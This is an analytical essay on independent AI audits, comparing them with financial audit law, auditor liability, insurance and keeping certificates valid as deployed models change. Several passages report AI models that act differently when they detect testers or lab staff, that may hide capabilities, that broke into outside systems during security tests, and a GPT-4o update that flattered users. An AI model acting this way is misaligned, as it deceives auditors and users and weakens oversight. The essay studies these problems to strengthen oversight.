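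A school that reads "tested for bioweapons risk" is entitled to assume that the test was competent. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person seemed to come from an AI laboratory. Some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

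An auditor's test score may therefore understate what the model would do for an ordinary user. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling everyday use does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right, and a standard could require both sampling and testing. Until such a standard exists, the auditor should at least report what information available to the model could have revealed who was testing it.

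Checking whether a company follows its own rules is the easiest of the four to promise. Illinois will make it a legal duty from 2028. If an auditor then signs without reading the records, that will be deficient performance, which neither new standards nor better explanations will do much to fix. Readers can still wrongly treat compliance as evidence of safety. Desai makes the related point that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the audit's scope.

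Concealment is harder to deal with, whether a company falsifies its records or a model hides what it can do. Only the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose is meant to rule out material deception by the company, and nobody could provide that level in January 2026. A guarantee is therefore too much to expect, but readers can reasonably expect the auditor to look for signs of deception, as financial auditors must look for signs of fraud. No recognised standard for AI audits sets out how thorough this search should be.

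An honest search can still miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. AI agents scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

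An auditor that had relied on the first scan would have reported three incidents in good faith. The wider search was far better, but it used Claude to review records of Claude's own behaviour. An auditor would want people or another company's model to check a sample of those records, including some of the 98% that the first pass had set aside. It could also plant some incidents before the search and publish how many were found. If the search found 17 of 20 planted incidents, readers would learn more from that result than from a statement that the auditor had found no evidence of concealment.

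### METR's review of October 2026

METR came closer than most evaluators to writing an opinion that states its grounds and limits. On 20 October 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the overall risk was low, based on eight claims. Two of these were that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that other measures would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knew about. Anthropic also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

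Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. Their main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the models were not capable enough to do that much harm, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

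The reason a model's risk is low affects how long readers can rely on that conclusion. If safeguards keep the risk low, a somewhat more capable model may be safe too, but if the risk is low because the model is not very capable, the conclusion may not hold for the next one.

The doubt about methods also changes how much the reassurance is worth. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. A method that reports low risk 90% of the time when risk really is low, and 60% of the time when it is high, will not help much:

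P(high risk, given a report of low risk) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

With a better method, one that reported low risk only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the figure would fall to about 3%. These percentages are invented, and METR gave none, but a reader who knows that an evaluator doubts its methods should choose a figure closer to the first case.

Jurkovic and colleagues stated the review's limits at the top, including their reliance on Anthropic's internal report and the company's right to veto publication. They called the review "relatively lightweight". They also disclosed that Anthropic had suggested changes and that METR had made minor ones to wording and method without changing any of its conclusions. The unused veto offers readers only limited reassurance, because they would probably never hear about a review that a company had vetoed.

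An earlier METR review separated the conclusion from the argument even more clearly. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey with vague questions, and counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the claim anyway, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what had changed after Anthropic responded.

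None of a financial auditor's categories fits an opinion like this well. A clean opinion would suggest that Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, and an adverse one would suggest that the risk was high. AI auditors should therefore state separately whether they agree with the company's conclusion and whether the company's evidence supports it.

Such opinions are easily shortened when people repeat them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in a heading about the October review that METR questioned the methodology "But Affirms Risk is Low". This is fairer than most readers' summaries would be, but "affirms" is stronger than a best guess, and the heading omits the reason. Evaluators who do not want others to choose the short version should write one themselves.

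### Two versions of the same conclusion

Suppose the hypothetical auditor examines the developer for the first half of 2028, during which the developer makes 12 material changes to its model. The auditor finds one breach of the safety framework, and a bioweapons test gives a score below the developer's limit. It could publish this:

> We independently audited the developer's AI model against its comprehensive safety framework. The developer substantially complied, and our testing found no evidence of dangerous bioweapons capability.

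The auditor could defend every statement in court, but most readers would conclude that experts had found the model safe. They would not know that the developer had written the framework and broken a rule, or which version the auditor had tested. They also could not tell whether "no evidence" followed a month of hard testing or an afternoon of it.

A clearer version would be longer, but its first two sentences would be enough for someone who read nothing else:

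> **In our opinion, the developer followed its safety framework in all material respects from 1 January to 30 June 2028, except that staff released one change before the responsible manager had approved it. We give no opinion on whether the model is safe.** The developer wrote the framework, and we have not judged whether its limits are strict enough. We read the test records for all 12 changes and repeated three of the tests, chosen at random. Our results matched the developer's. If staff had falsified one of the 12 records, there was a three-in-four chance that we would not have repeated that test. On 20 June we ran a bioweapons test on the version then in use, with web search switched on. The model scored 14%, and the developer's limit is 20%, but nobody has established what score would be dangerous. The model may have recognised the test and answered differently. Our result applies only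 to that version. The developer removed two passages about security before publication, neither of which affects our conclusions. The developer chose us and paid us $6 million, which is 12% of our yearly revenue.

Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The draft would need recommendations to follow this structure fully. It also states the chance of missing a false record instead of using a label such as AAL-2, which few readers would understand. METR used a similar layout for its study of four companies, which opened with the dates it covered and a statement about redactions. The redaction statement can be the hardest part to write. In its November study of Anthropic, METR found that some of the redacted material was difficult to describe without revealing it.

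The experiments on financial audit reports give some reason to doubt the draft too. Its candour and precise numbers might make readers trust the developer more, as the expanded reports did in 1991. Whoever sets the standard should test both versions on several hundred people like the intended users. They could ask each person whether the auditor had called the model safe, what it had tested, whose rules it had used and whether it would have caught a lie. A version that left readers believing nothing would also fail, since this auditor did establish several useful facts.

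The auditor also needs some control over the text that people see. The Illinois Act does not require the developer's public summary to use the auditor's words. A developer could accurately report that its auditor had found substantial compliance and disclose the exception only in the redacted copy. Legislators could prevent this by requiring every summary, and any advertisement that mentions the audit, to reproduce the auditor's opening sentences in full.

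## Deciding who pays when a certificate proves wrong

An auditor can word its opinion carefully and still be wrong because it did poor work. The client can sue because it has a contract with the auditor. Outsiders who relied on the opinion often lose more than the client, but courts have disagreed for almost a century about which of them may sue.

### Thirty-two copies of a balance sheet

In February 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of about $1.07 million. Stern was insolvent. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) described how one of Stern's employees had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to a ledger total that a junior auditor had just finished. The auditors never checked the entry. The 17 invoices behind it had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers.

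Touche gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet. It knew that Stern would show them to banks and other creditors, but not which ones. One copy went to Ultramares, a finance company, which relied on it when lending Stern money and lost much of that money when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for Touche's negligence.

Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, accepted that a jury could find the audit negligent but threw out the award. He reasoned that if auditors owed a duty of care to everyone who might see a balance sheet, one slip could expose them to "a liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Cardozo distinguished an earlier case in which public weighers had certified the wrong weight for some beans and had to compensate the buyer. The seller had ordered the weight certificate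 for that buyer's use, while Touche had worked mainly for Stern.

Outsiders could still sue an auditor for fraud, which included claiming knowledge the auditor did not have. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. According to EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*, Cardozo reasoned that extreme negligence could amount to fraud even if the auditor had not meant to deceive anyone.

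### Widening the duty, then narrowing it

The American Law Institute, a private body that summarises case law, offered a compromise in its 1977 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under section 552, an auditor owes a duty of care to a limited group of people if it knows that the client will give them the report and what kind of transaction they will use it for, even if it doesn't know their names. If Stern had told Touche that it wanted the certificate to get a bank loan, whichever bank it eventually chose could have sued. Many American states now follow a version of this rule.

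New Jersey's Supreme Court went much further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). The Rosenblum family had sold its businesses to Giant Stores in exchange for Giant shares, which became worthless after a fraud that the auditor, Touche Ross, had missed. The court held that an auditor owes a duty to anyone it should reasonably foresee receiving the accounts from the company and relying on them for a proper business purpose. The argument for this rule, reproduced in Alexi's *What is the effect of a liability-imposing rule of liability for auditors*, was that wider liability may make audits more thorough, and that the audited businesses would bear much of the extra cost. Few other states adopted the rule, and New Jersey's legislature overturned it in 1995.

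Britain's House of Lords defined an auditor's duty of care narrowly in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then taken it over. It alleged that Fidelity's reported profit of £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000. The judges held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty, either as a member of the public or as an existing shareholder buying more shares, because the law required audits to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to guide investment decisions.

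California had followed a rule like New Jersey's since 1986, but its Supreme Court abandoned that rule in a case about Osborne Computer, whose auditor, Arthur Young, had approved accounts showing an operating profit of $69,000. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, Lucas (1992) reports that the investors' expert identified more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and calculated that Osborne had actually lost over $3 million. The court nevertheless allowed only the client to sue for ordinary negligence. According to LexPlug's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, an outsider can sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor meant to supply the information for that person's benefit in a known transaction or one substantially like it.

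Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas and the majority gave three main reasons for limiting auditors' liability. The company prepares its own accounts, so making the auditor pay for everything could be out of proportion to its fault. Investors and lenders can protect themselves by investigating the company or paying for their own audit. Heavier liability might also make auditors avoid risky clients without making audits more accurate. Justice Joyce Kennard dissented, seeing no good reason to exempt accountants from the usual principle, quoted in *Bily v. Arthur Young and Co*, that negligent professionals are liable for all the injuries they could reasonably have foreseen.

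In *Industrial Indemnity Co. v. Touche Ross & Co* (1993), a California appeals court applied the new rule to a jury verdict reached almost a year before the rule was adopted.

### What investors must prove

American investors can also sue under federal securities law, where the burden of proof depends on the kind of document. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers accounts in the documents a company files to sell securities. Buyers need not prove that the auditor was negligent or, usually, that they read the accounts. The auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts were true.

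Investors who sue over a company's later reports mostly rely on an anti-fraud rule that the SEC made under a 1934 Act. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the head of a small brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into accounts that did not exist. The customers sued the brokerage's auditor, arguing that a competent auditor would have discovered that he let nobody else open his mail, and then uncovered the fraud. The Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough, because the 1934 Act required an intent to deceive. Lower courts have generally accepted extreme recklessness as well.

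Investors don't need to have read these reports either. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that people who buy shares in an efficient market rely on the price, and that the price reflects public statements about the company. Financial law therefore already has two ways to compensate people who never saw the auditor's opinion.

### Dividing $2 billion

Suppose the developer's model causes $2 billion of harm. A court finds the developer 85% at fault and its auditor 15% at fault, for carelessly giving a clean opinion. The developer is insolvent and can pay nothing. Assume the victims have a right to sue the auditor.

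Under joint liability, each wrongdoer owes the victims the whole sum and may then ask the others to repay their shares. If an auditor is 15% responsible for a $2 billion loss and an insolvent developer is responsible for the rest, the auditor owes the full $2 billion, and its $1.7 billion claim against the developer is worthless. Under proportionate liability, the auditor owes only its 15% share, $300 million, and the victims bear the developer's share.

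Audit firms complained that joint liability made them pay for their clients' frauds because they were the only defendants left with money. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which replaced joint liability with proportionate liability for most securities-fraud claims. Defendants who knowingly broke the law and auditors sued under section 11 are still jointly liable.

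The 1995 Act does not leave the whole of an insolvent defendant's share with the victims. If the $2 billion consisted of investors' losses and the Act applied, the calculation would go as follows:

1. The auditor owes its own 15%, or $300 million.
2. It must also contribute to the developer's unpaid $1.7 billion according to its share of fault, which gives 0.15 × $1.7 billion = $255 million.
3. The Act limits this extra contribution to half of the auditor's own share, so it falls to $150 million.
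4. The total is $450 million.

The limit does not apply to small investors, meaning individuals with a net worth below $200,000 who have lost more than a tenth of it. The auditor must pay them in full. If they had suffered $100 million of the losses, the auditor would owe them another $85 million from the developer's share, bringing its total to $535 million.

Germany instead limits how much an auditor owes. For ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company, the limit is €16 million, raised from €4 million in 2021 after the Wirecard scandal. No limit applies if the auditor was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The claim belongs to the audited company and its affiliates, so anyone else harmed would generally need another legal basis to sue.

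| Rule | Most the auditor could owe | Most its $100 million of insurance could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Proportionate share alone | $300 million | $100 million |
| 1995 Act, no small investors | $450 million | $100 million |
| German limit, ordinary negligence | €16 million, to the client | €16 million |

The choice between the first three rules would matter greatly to one of the four large accounting firms. In 2019 PwC paid $335 million to settle a claim over its audits of Colonial Bank, after a judge had ordered it to pay $625 million. The American deposit insurer brought the claim for the failed bank, which shows that a client's receiver can sue when outsiders may not. But the hypothetical auditor, with $50 million of revenue, would collapse under any of the three rules. Its victims would collect about $100 million, or 5% of their losses, and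 less if its legal costs came out of the same policy. The German limit would leave most of the insurance unused.

### What liability buys

When an auditor is small, liability does not work very well either to compensate victims or to make the auditor more careful. Suppose an extra test would cost $1 million and reduce the chance of the $2 billion accident by one in a thousand. The test is worth doing, because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. But an auditor that has $20 million of its own assets, and whose insurer pays first, can lose at most $20 million, so the test reduces its expected loss by only $20,000. Raising its liability from $300 million to $2 billion would not change that figure.

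The insurer has more at stake, but its expected saving is only $100,000. A solvent developer would save $1.7 million by having the test done, even if it paid only its own share of the damages. Rules that keep developers liable are therefore likely to prevent more harm than rules that hold small auditors liable.

Evidence from finance suggests that liability changes what auditors do. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compared states with different rules on who may sue an auditor. When a struggling client was based in a state that gave outsiders wider rights to sue, its auditor was more likely to warn that it might fail. These auditors may have investigated more carefully, or they may have added warnings to protect themselves.

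*Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, by Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan (2001), examined companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors had warned about them less often after the 1995 Act than before it. All the companies failed, so a warning would have been correct in every case. But the study did not include companies that survived, so it cannot show whether auditors also stopped giving false warnings about those.

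*Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compared companies' accounts from just before and just after they first sold shares to the public. Auditors faced the stricter section 11 rules only for the earlier accounts. Those accounts were more cautious, and auditors charged more to audit them. This is better evidence that liability affects the figures themselves, although companies about to sell shares differ in other ways too.

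Liability may have limits as an incentive, however. British audit firms used to be partnerships in which partners could lose their houses if the firm could not pay a claim. Clive Lennox and Bing Li studied firms that switched to limited liability and found little sign that audits got worse (*The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, 2012). Partners could still lose their careers, reputations and money in the firm, which may have been enough to keep them careful.

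Liability makes auditors cautious in some ways that don't help readers. In 2002 a Scottish judge refused to dismiss a bank's claim against an auditor, partly because the auditor had not disclaimed responsibility to the bank. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, then recommended wording, still in use, in which auditors accept responsibility only to the company and its shareholders as a body. An AI auditor could copy this and publish a certificate publicly while denying that anyone outside the developer may rely on it.

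Very large claims could also destroy one of the four large firms, a risk that already makes regulators hesitate to punish them severely.

### Who could sue an AI auditor

The cases about accountants would give some business customers of an AI company a claim. Suppose a hospital loses money because a certified model gives its billing department bad advice. Its position would depend on how it came to use the certificate:

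| Rule | Hospital the auditor knew would receive the report | Hospital that found the report on the developer's website | Patient who never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | Only if the auditor did the work mainly for the hospital's use | No | No |
| *Restatement* and *Bily* | Yes, if the auditor knew what the hospital would use it for | Probably not | No |
| *Rosenblum* | Yes | Probably | No |
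| *Caparo* | Possibly, if the auditor knew what the hospital would use it for | No | No |

A Massachusetts court that rejected the *Rosenblum* rule pointed out that the client controls who receives an audit report (the opinion is reproduced in Harvard University's *Economic Harm*). That reasoning is weaker for AI certificates that the law requires developers to publish. An Illinois auditor will know from the start that anyone can read its report, but not who will use it or for what.

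More importantly, these rules were made for people who lost money by relying on something they read. Most victims of a cyberattack on a water system, or of a weapon built with a model's help, will never have heard of the certificate. They also could not have paid for their own audit, as the court in *Bily* expected investors to do. If they must prove they relied on the auditor's words, they will almost always lose.

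Courts have long treated physical injuries differently from financial losses. In 1916, Cardozo ruled that Buick owed a duty to a driver who was hurt when a wheel collapsed, even though the driver had bought the car from a dealer. He later contrasted that kind of danger, in *Ultramares*, with "the explosive power resident in words". An AI certificate can involve both, because the auditor publishes words about something that can physically injure people.

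In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, the product certifier that had approved the design. Under section 324A of the *Restatement*, someone who carelessly performs a safety service for one person can be liable for physical harm to another. It can be enough that the manufacturer relied on the service or that the careless work increased the danger, even if the victim did not rely on the service.

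The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times in ten years, always with notice, and never examined its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2017 the European Court of Justice decided that EU law did not give certifiers a general duty to inspect products, but the court left national courts to decide when certifiers had to pay patients. The Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV negligent in 2021. PIP could not have sold the implants in Europe without TÜV's certificate, though few patients are likely to have read it.

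A similar claim against an AI auditor would be strongest where the developer needed the certificate to release its model. Illinois does not require a favourable opinion before release, so the auditor could argue that the developer would have released the model anyway. The victim would also have to prove that a careful auditor would have found the fault, and that the certificate covered the version of the model that caused the injury.

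Legislators could remove much of the uncertainty by adapting section 11. Physically injured people would not have to prove reliance, but they would still have to show that their harm was a kind the audit was meant to prevent. The auditor would have a defence if it could show that it had investigated reasonably. This would answer much of Cardozo's worry, because the auditor would know in advance which dangers it might have to pay for, though not who the victims would be.

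### How California dropped its legal shield

Some proposals offer developers legal protection in return for being audited. The original version of California's SB 813, which concerns verification organizations, would have made certification a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except where the defendant had acted intentionally (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). It would have protected companies that used a certified model as well as its developer.

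The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee also feared that competing certifiers would lower their standards, since the only penalty they risked was losing their designation. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

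Supporters of the bill wanted certification to give developers legal clarity and a reason to exceed the minimum. Consumer lawyers replied that courts could already consider whether a company had met a good standard, and they saw no reason why an injured person should lose the right to sue if the standard was bad.

The bill then lost its shield in stages:

| Version | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit over harm |
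|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim, unless the harm was intentional |
| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence showed otherwise |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified in the bill's main provisions |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, without settling the case |

In the May version, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the presumption protected only developers. A court could set it aside on any admissible evidence it found contrary, so it may not have helped developers much. By January, the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer included the presumption.

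The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, makes an audit performed under standards identified through the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can use a clean report to argue that it was careful, and a victim can use a critical one to argue that the developer ignored a warning. The law creates no liability merely for failing to meet one of those standards. This is sensible, provided judges and juries ask how thorough the audit was. Otherwise, a jury might give three weeks of reading documents as much weight as ten months of testing.

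Under the first draft, the victims in the $2 billion example might have collected nothing, because the certificate would have protected the developer and the rules on reliance could have protected the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap. They think shielding developers from liability is easiest to justify when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that the best safeguards could not have prevented. They also think that giving developers a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off than giving them no shield.

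### Illinois penalises only the developer

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, sets civil penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publish a required document or follow the developer's own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Act gives victims no new right to sue but preserves any rights they have under other laws.

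These sums are small for the companies concerned. The hypothetical developer takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. If it skipped its first audit and a court counted the missing report as a second violation, the maximum penalty would be $4 million, less than the $6 million audit fee. A company of that size would probably get audited anyway to avoid bad publicity, but the penalty gives it little financial reason to.

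The Act has no penalty for a careless auditor. But the auditor's report could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework, so the developer has a reason to press for a milder report. A separate Illinois law shields licensed accountants from most negligence claims by people other than their clients. The exception is when the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person suing. An AI auditor without an accountancy licence would not have this protection, so two firms could do the same audit and face different claims.

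California can remove an auditor from its register, but industry groups have called for more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups, which wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. These groups represent companies that might be audited, and those companies could share the damages with a liable auditor. But victims also have an interest in being able to sue the auditor.

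### Paying through insurance

If auditors cannot pay for large accidents, insurance is the obvious alternative. In 2002 the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and that the insurer hire the auditor. Each company would publish its premium and amount of cover. Investors would see from a high premium that the insurer, with its own money at stake, distrusted the accounts, even if the auditor had given a clean opinion.

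An AI developer could publish its premium too, and readers might understand it more easily than an audit report. But insurers base premiums on past losses, and they have almost no record of losses from AI catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI, while others have started to offer special policies for it. The researchers want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions, and to insist that AI companies they buy from have explicit cover. They expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

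Nuclear insurance is one model for covering rarer disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large American reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Act also limits the industry's liability, so victims of an even larger accident would depend on Congress for further help.

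With a similar fund, the other five signatories of the White House accord could cover the hypothetical $2 billion by paying $400 million each. Each developer would then have a reason to want its competitors to hire strict auditors. But careful companies would pay for a careless one, so the fund should charge developers with weak audits more in advance.

### Whether to shield AI auditors

The best argument for protecting auditors is that their risk is out of proportion to their pay. The hypothetical auditor earns $1 million of profit a year from the developer, so its $300 million share of the damages equals 300 years of profit. A charity that tests models for free would have no profit to offset the risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, which most need examining. Insurers may also refuse to cover them.

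However, an auditor with complete protection from liability could sign almost anything and risk only its reputation. That risk is a weaker deterrent in AI than in finance, because a bad audit may never come to light if no accident follows. Victims would also be unable to sue the auditor, one of the few defendants that might still be solvent after the developer failed.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the law treats suits by developers differently from suits by victims. A developer might sue an auditor because a critical report drove away customers or lowered its share price. This danger, which Brundage and colleagues mention, gives auditors a reason to be lenient. A victim would sue because a favourable report was careless, which gives auditors a reason to be strict. Legislators should therefore protect good-faith criticism much more strongly than careless approval.

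Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting only auditors that follow established best practices, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse confidential information. They also want at least one party to remain liable for harm within the scope of the audit. These are good conditions, but AI auditing has few established practices for a court to apply. Until it has more, a financial limit on liability would be easier to administer than a test of which auditors deserve protection.

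The limit could be ten times the audit fee, which would be $60 million for the hypothetical auditor. The auditor should carry at least that much insurance, and the limit should not apply if it signed a report it knew was false or recklessly ignored signs of danger. Victims could then count on the $60 million, though it would cover only 3% of their losses. Most of the rest would have to come from the developer or its insurers, so the law should make the developer prove that it can pay before it releases the model.

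## Keeping a certificate valid when the system changes

A certificate that is correct when the auditor signs it can be wrong a month later, because a deployed model keeps changing. Financial accounts describe a year that has already ended, but companies keep changing too, and financial auditors have long had rules about what an opinion covers and what to do when it stops being reliable.

### How financial auditors deal with change

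An auditor usually signs some weeks after the year ends. PCAOB's *AS 2801* separates events in those weeks that reveal conditions already present at year-end from events that reflect conditions that arose later. Suppose a company closes its books on 31 December and a large customer goes bankrupt in January after a long decline. The customer was already unlikely to pay in December, so the company must lower its year-end figures. If a fire in January ruined the customer instead, the December figures were right and the company doesn't change them, though it may have to disclose the loss.

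The auditor looks for such events until it signs the audit report. It reads the latest accounts and meeting minutes, questions managers and the company's lawyers, and has senior managers confirm in writing that they know of nothing else.

An AI auditor could do the same. Say it tests the hypothetical developer's model on 20 June and signs its report on 15 August. If a user discovers a trick in July that would also have got past the June version's filter, the auditor should revise its finding. If the developer gives the model a web browser in July, the finding about the June version still stands, but readers need to know about the browser.

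Under PCAOB's *AS 2905*, an auditor that has signed its report has no duty to make further inquiries unless new information comes to its attention. If that information is reliable, concerns facts that existed when the auditor signed, and would have changed the report, the auditor considers whether people are still relying on the report. If they are, it asks the client to tell them. The client normally does this by publishing corrected accounts, or an immediate warning if the corrections will take a long time.

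If a client refuses, the auditor notifies every director and, unless its lawyer advises otherwise, tells regulators and anyone it knows to be relying on the report. Auditors don't know who most shareholders are, so telling a regulator is usually the only practical way to reach them. An AI auditor hired under the White House accord would have no obvious regulator to tell.

From 15 December 2026, PCAOB's *AS 2901* also covers auditors who discover after signing that their own work was deficient. They must respond unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report, and a report in the company's latest annual filing normally counts as relied on. A similar rule for AI certificates could treat a certificate's presence on the developer's website as evidence that people rely on it.

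Between annual audits, American public companies publish quarterly accounts, which their auditors review. The auditor mainly analyses the figures and questions the staff responsible for them. The PCAOB's *AS 4105 ARM Amendment* calls this "substantially less in scope than an audit". The PCAOB says the purpose is to let the auditor report whether it is aware of any material changes the figures need. Investors therefore get a weaker check on the company's figures before the full annual audit.

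The internal control audit comes closest to what AI certification needs, because it covers processes that continue after the auditor leaves. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls were effective on one specified date, usually the last day of its financial year. The auditor needs evidence that the controls had been working for long enough before that date, which can be less than the whole year. In the report, the auditor must warn readers against assuming the result will hold in later periods, since conditions may change and staff may stop following the procedures.

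### Nvidia withdraws a conclusion

In the *Controls and Procedures* section of its *Form 10-K* (2026), Nvidia concluded that its controls over financial reporting were effective on 25 January 2026. PwC audited the controls as of the same date. On 4 December, Nvidia told investors in its *Notification of Late Filing* (2026) that they should no longer rely on the company's conclusion or on PwC's report about the controls.

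Nvidia had found material weaknesses, which are faults that create a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go unnoticed. Senior managers had failed to set an appropriate tone. They had also not reported relationships that could create conflicts of interest, so the people who prepare the accounts could not judge whether they needed to disclose them. Nvidia's hotline had received reports involving a former executive, but the outcomes never reached the right people, and company policy did not specify when to refer such matters to more senior people. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, notes that Nvidia usually files its detailed quarterly report on the day it announces results. This time it announced results on 17 November and then missed the deadline for the report.

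The withdrawal did not cover PwC's opinion on the published accounts themselves, and Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused any error in them. AI auditors will need to be as precise about what they withdraw, because a developer's safety practices can turn out to be poor before its model has hurt anyone.

The weaknesses also seem to have existed in January, so the standard warning about projecting the result forward does not explain what went wrong. PwC's report was unreliable for the date it covered, and 312 days passed before Nvidia decided that investors should stop relying on it. The hypothetical developer would make about 20 changes to its model in that time, so a warning that late would mostly concern versions nobody was still using.

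Auditors have to assess the tone that senior managers set, so this was part of PwC's job. But Nvidia's policies relied on those managers to report themselves, and it is unclear from the filing whether PwC could have found out another way. A developer that relies on engineers to report their own failed tests would have the same problem. Its auditor should pick some complaints from staff and follow each one to see who heard about it and what they did.

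### What changes in a deployed AI system

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Retraining is only one possible cause:

| What changes | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training makes the model more eager to please | Developer |
| Instructions | New standing instructions tell the model to be blunter | Developer, or a business customer |
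| Safeguards | The developer relaxes a filter that was blocking chemistry students | Developer |
| Connected tools | The model can now send email or run code | Developer, customer or the tool's owner |
| Surrounding software | A memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next | Developer or customer |
| Users' methods | Someone publishes a way of wording requests that gets past the filter | Anyone |

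An auditor who compared only the weights would miss most of these changes. The developer might not know about some of them either, such as a new tool a customer has connected or a trick circulating in a private chat group.

A routine update to an AI system can go wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to flatter users, encourage their anger and endorse bad decisions. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version.

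OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes, including greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. The new version did well in automated tests, and most users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. An auditor who repeated all of OpenAI's tests would probably have approved it too.

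### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a company's accounts, which do not change when an auditor examines them, a model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. It may do so even when the tester does not seem to work at an AI laboratory.

An earlier version of this problem came to light in 2015, when regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

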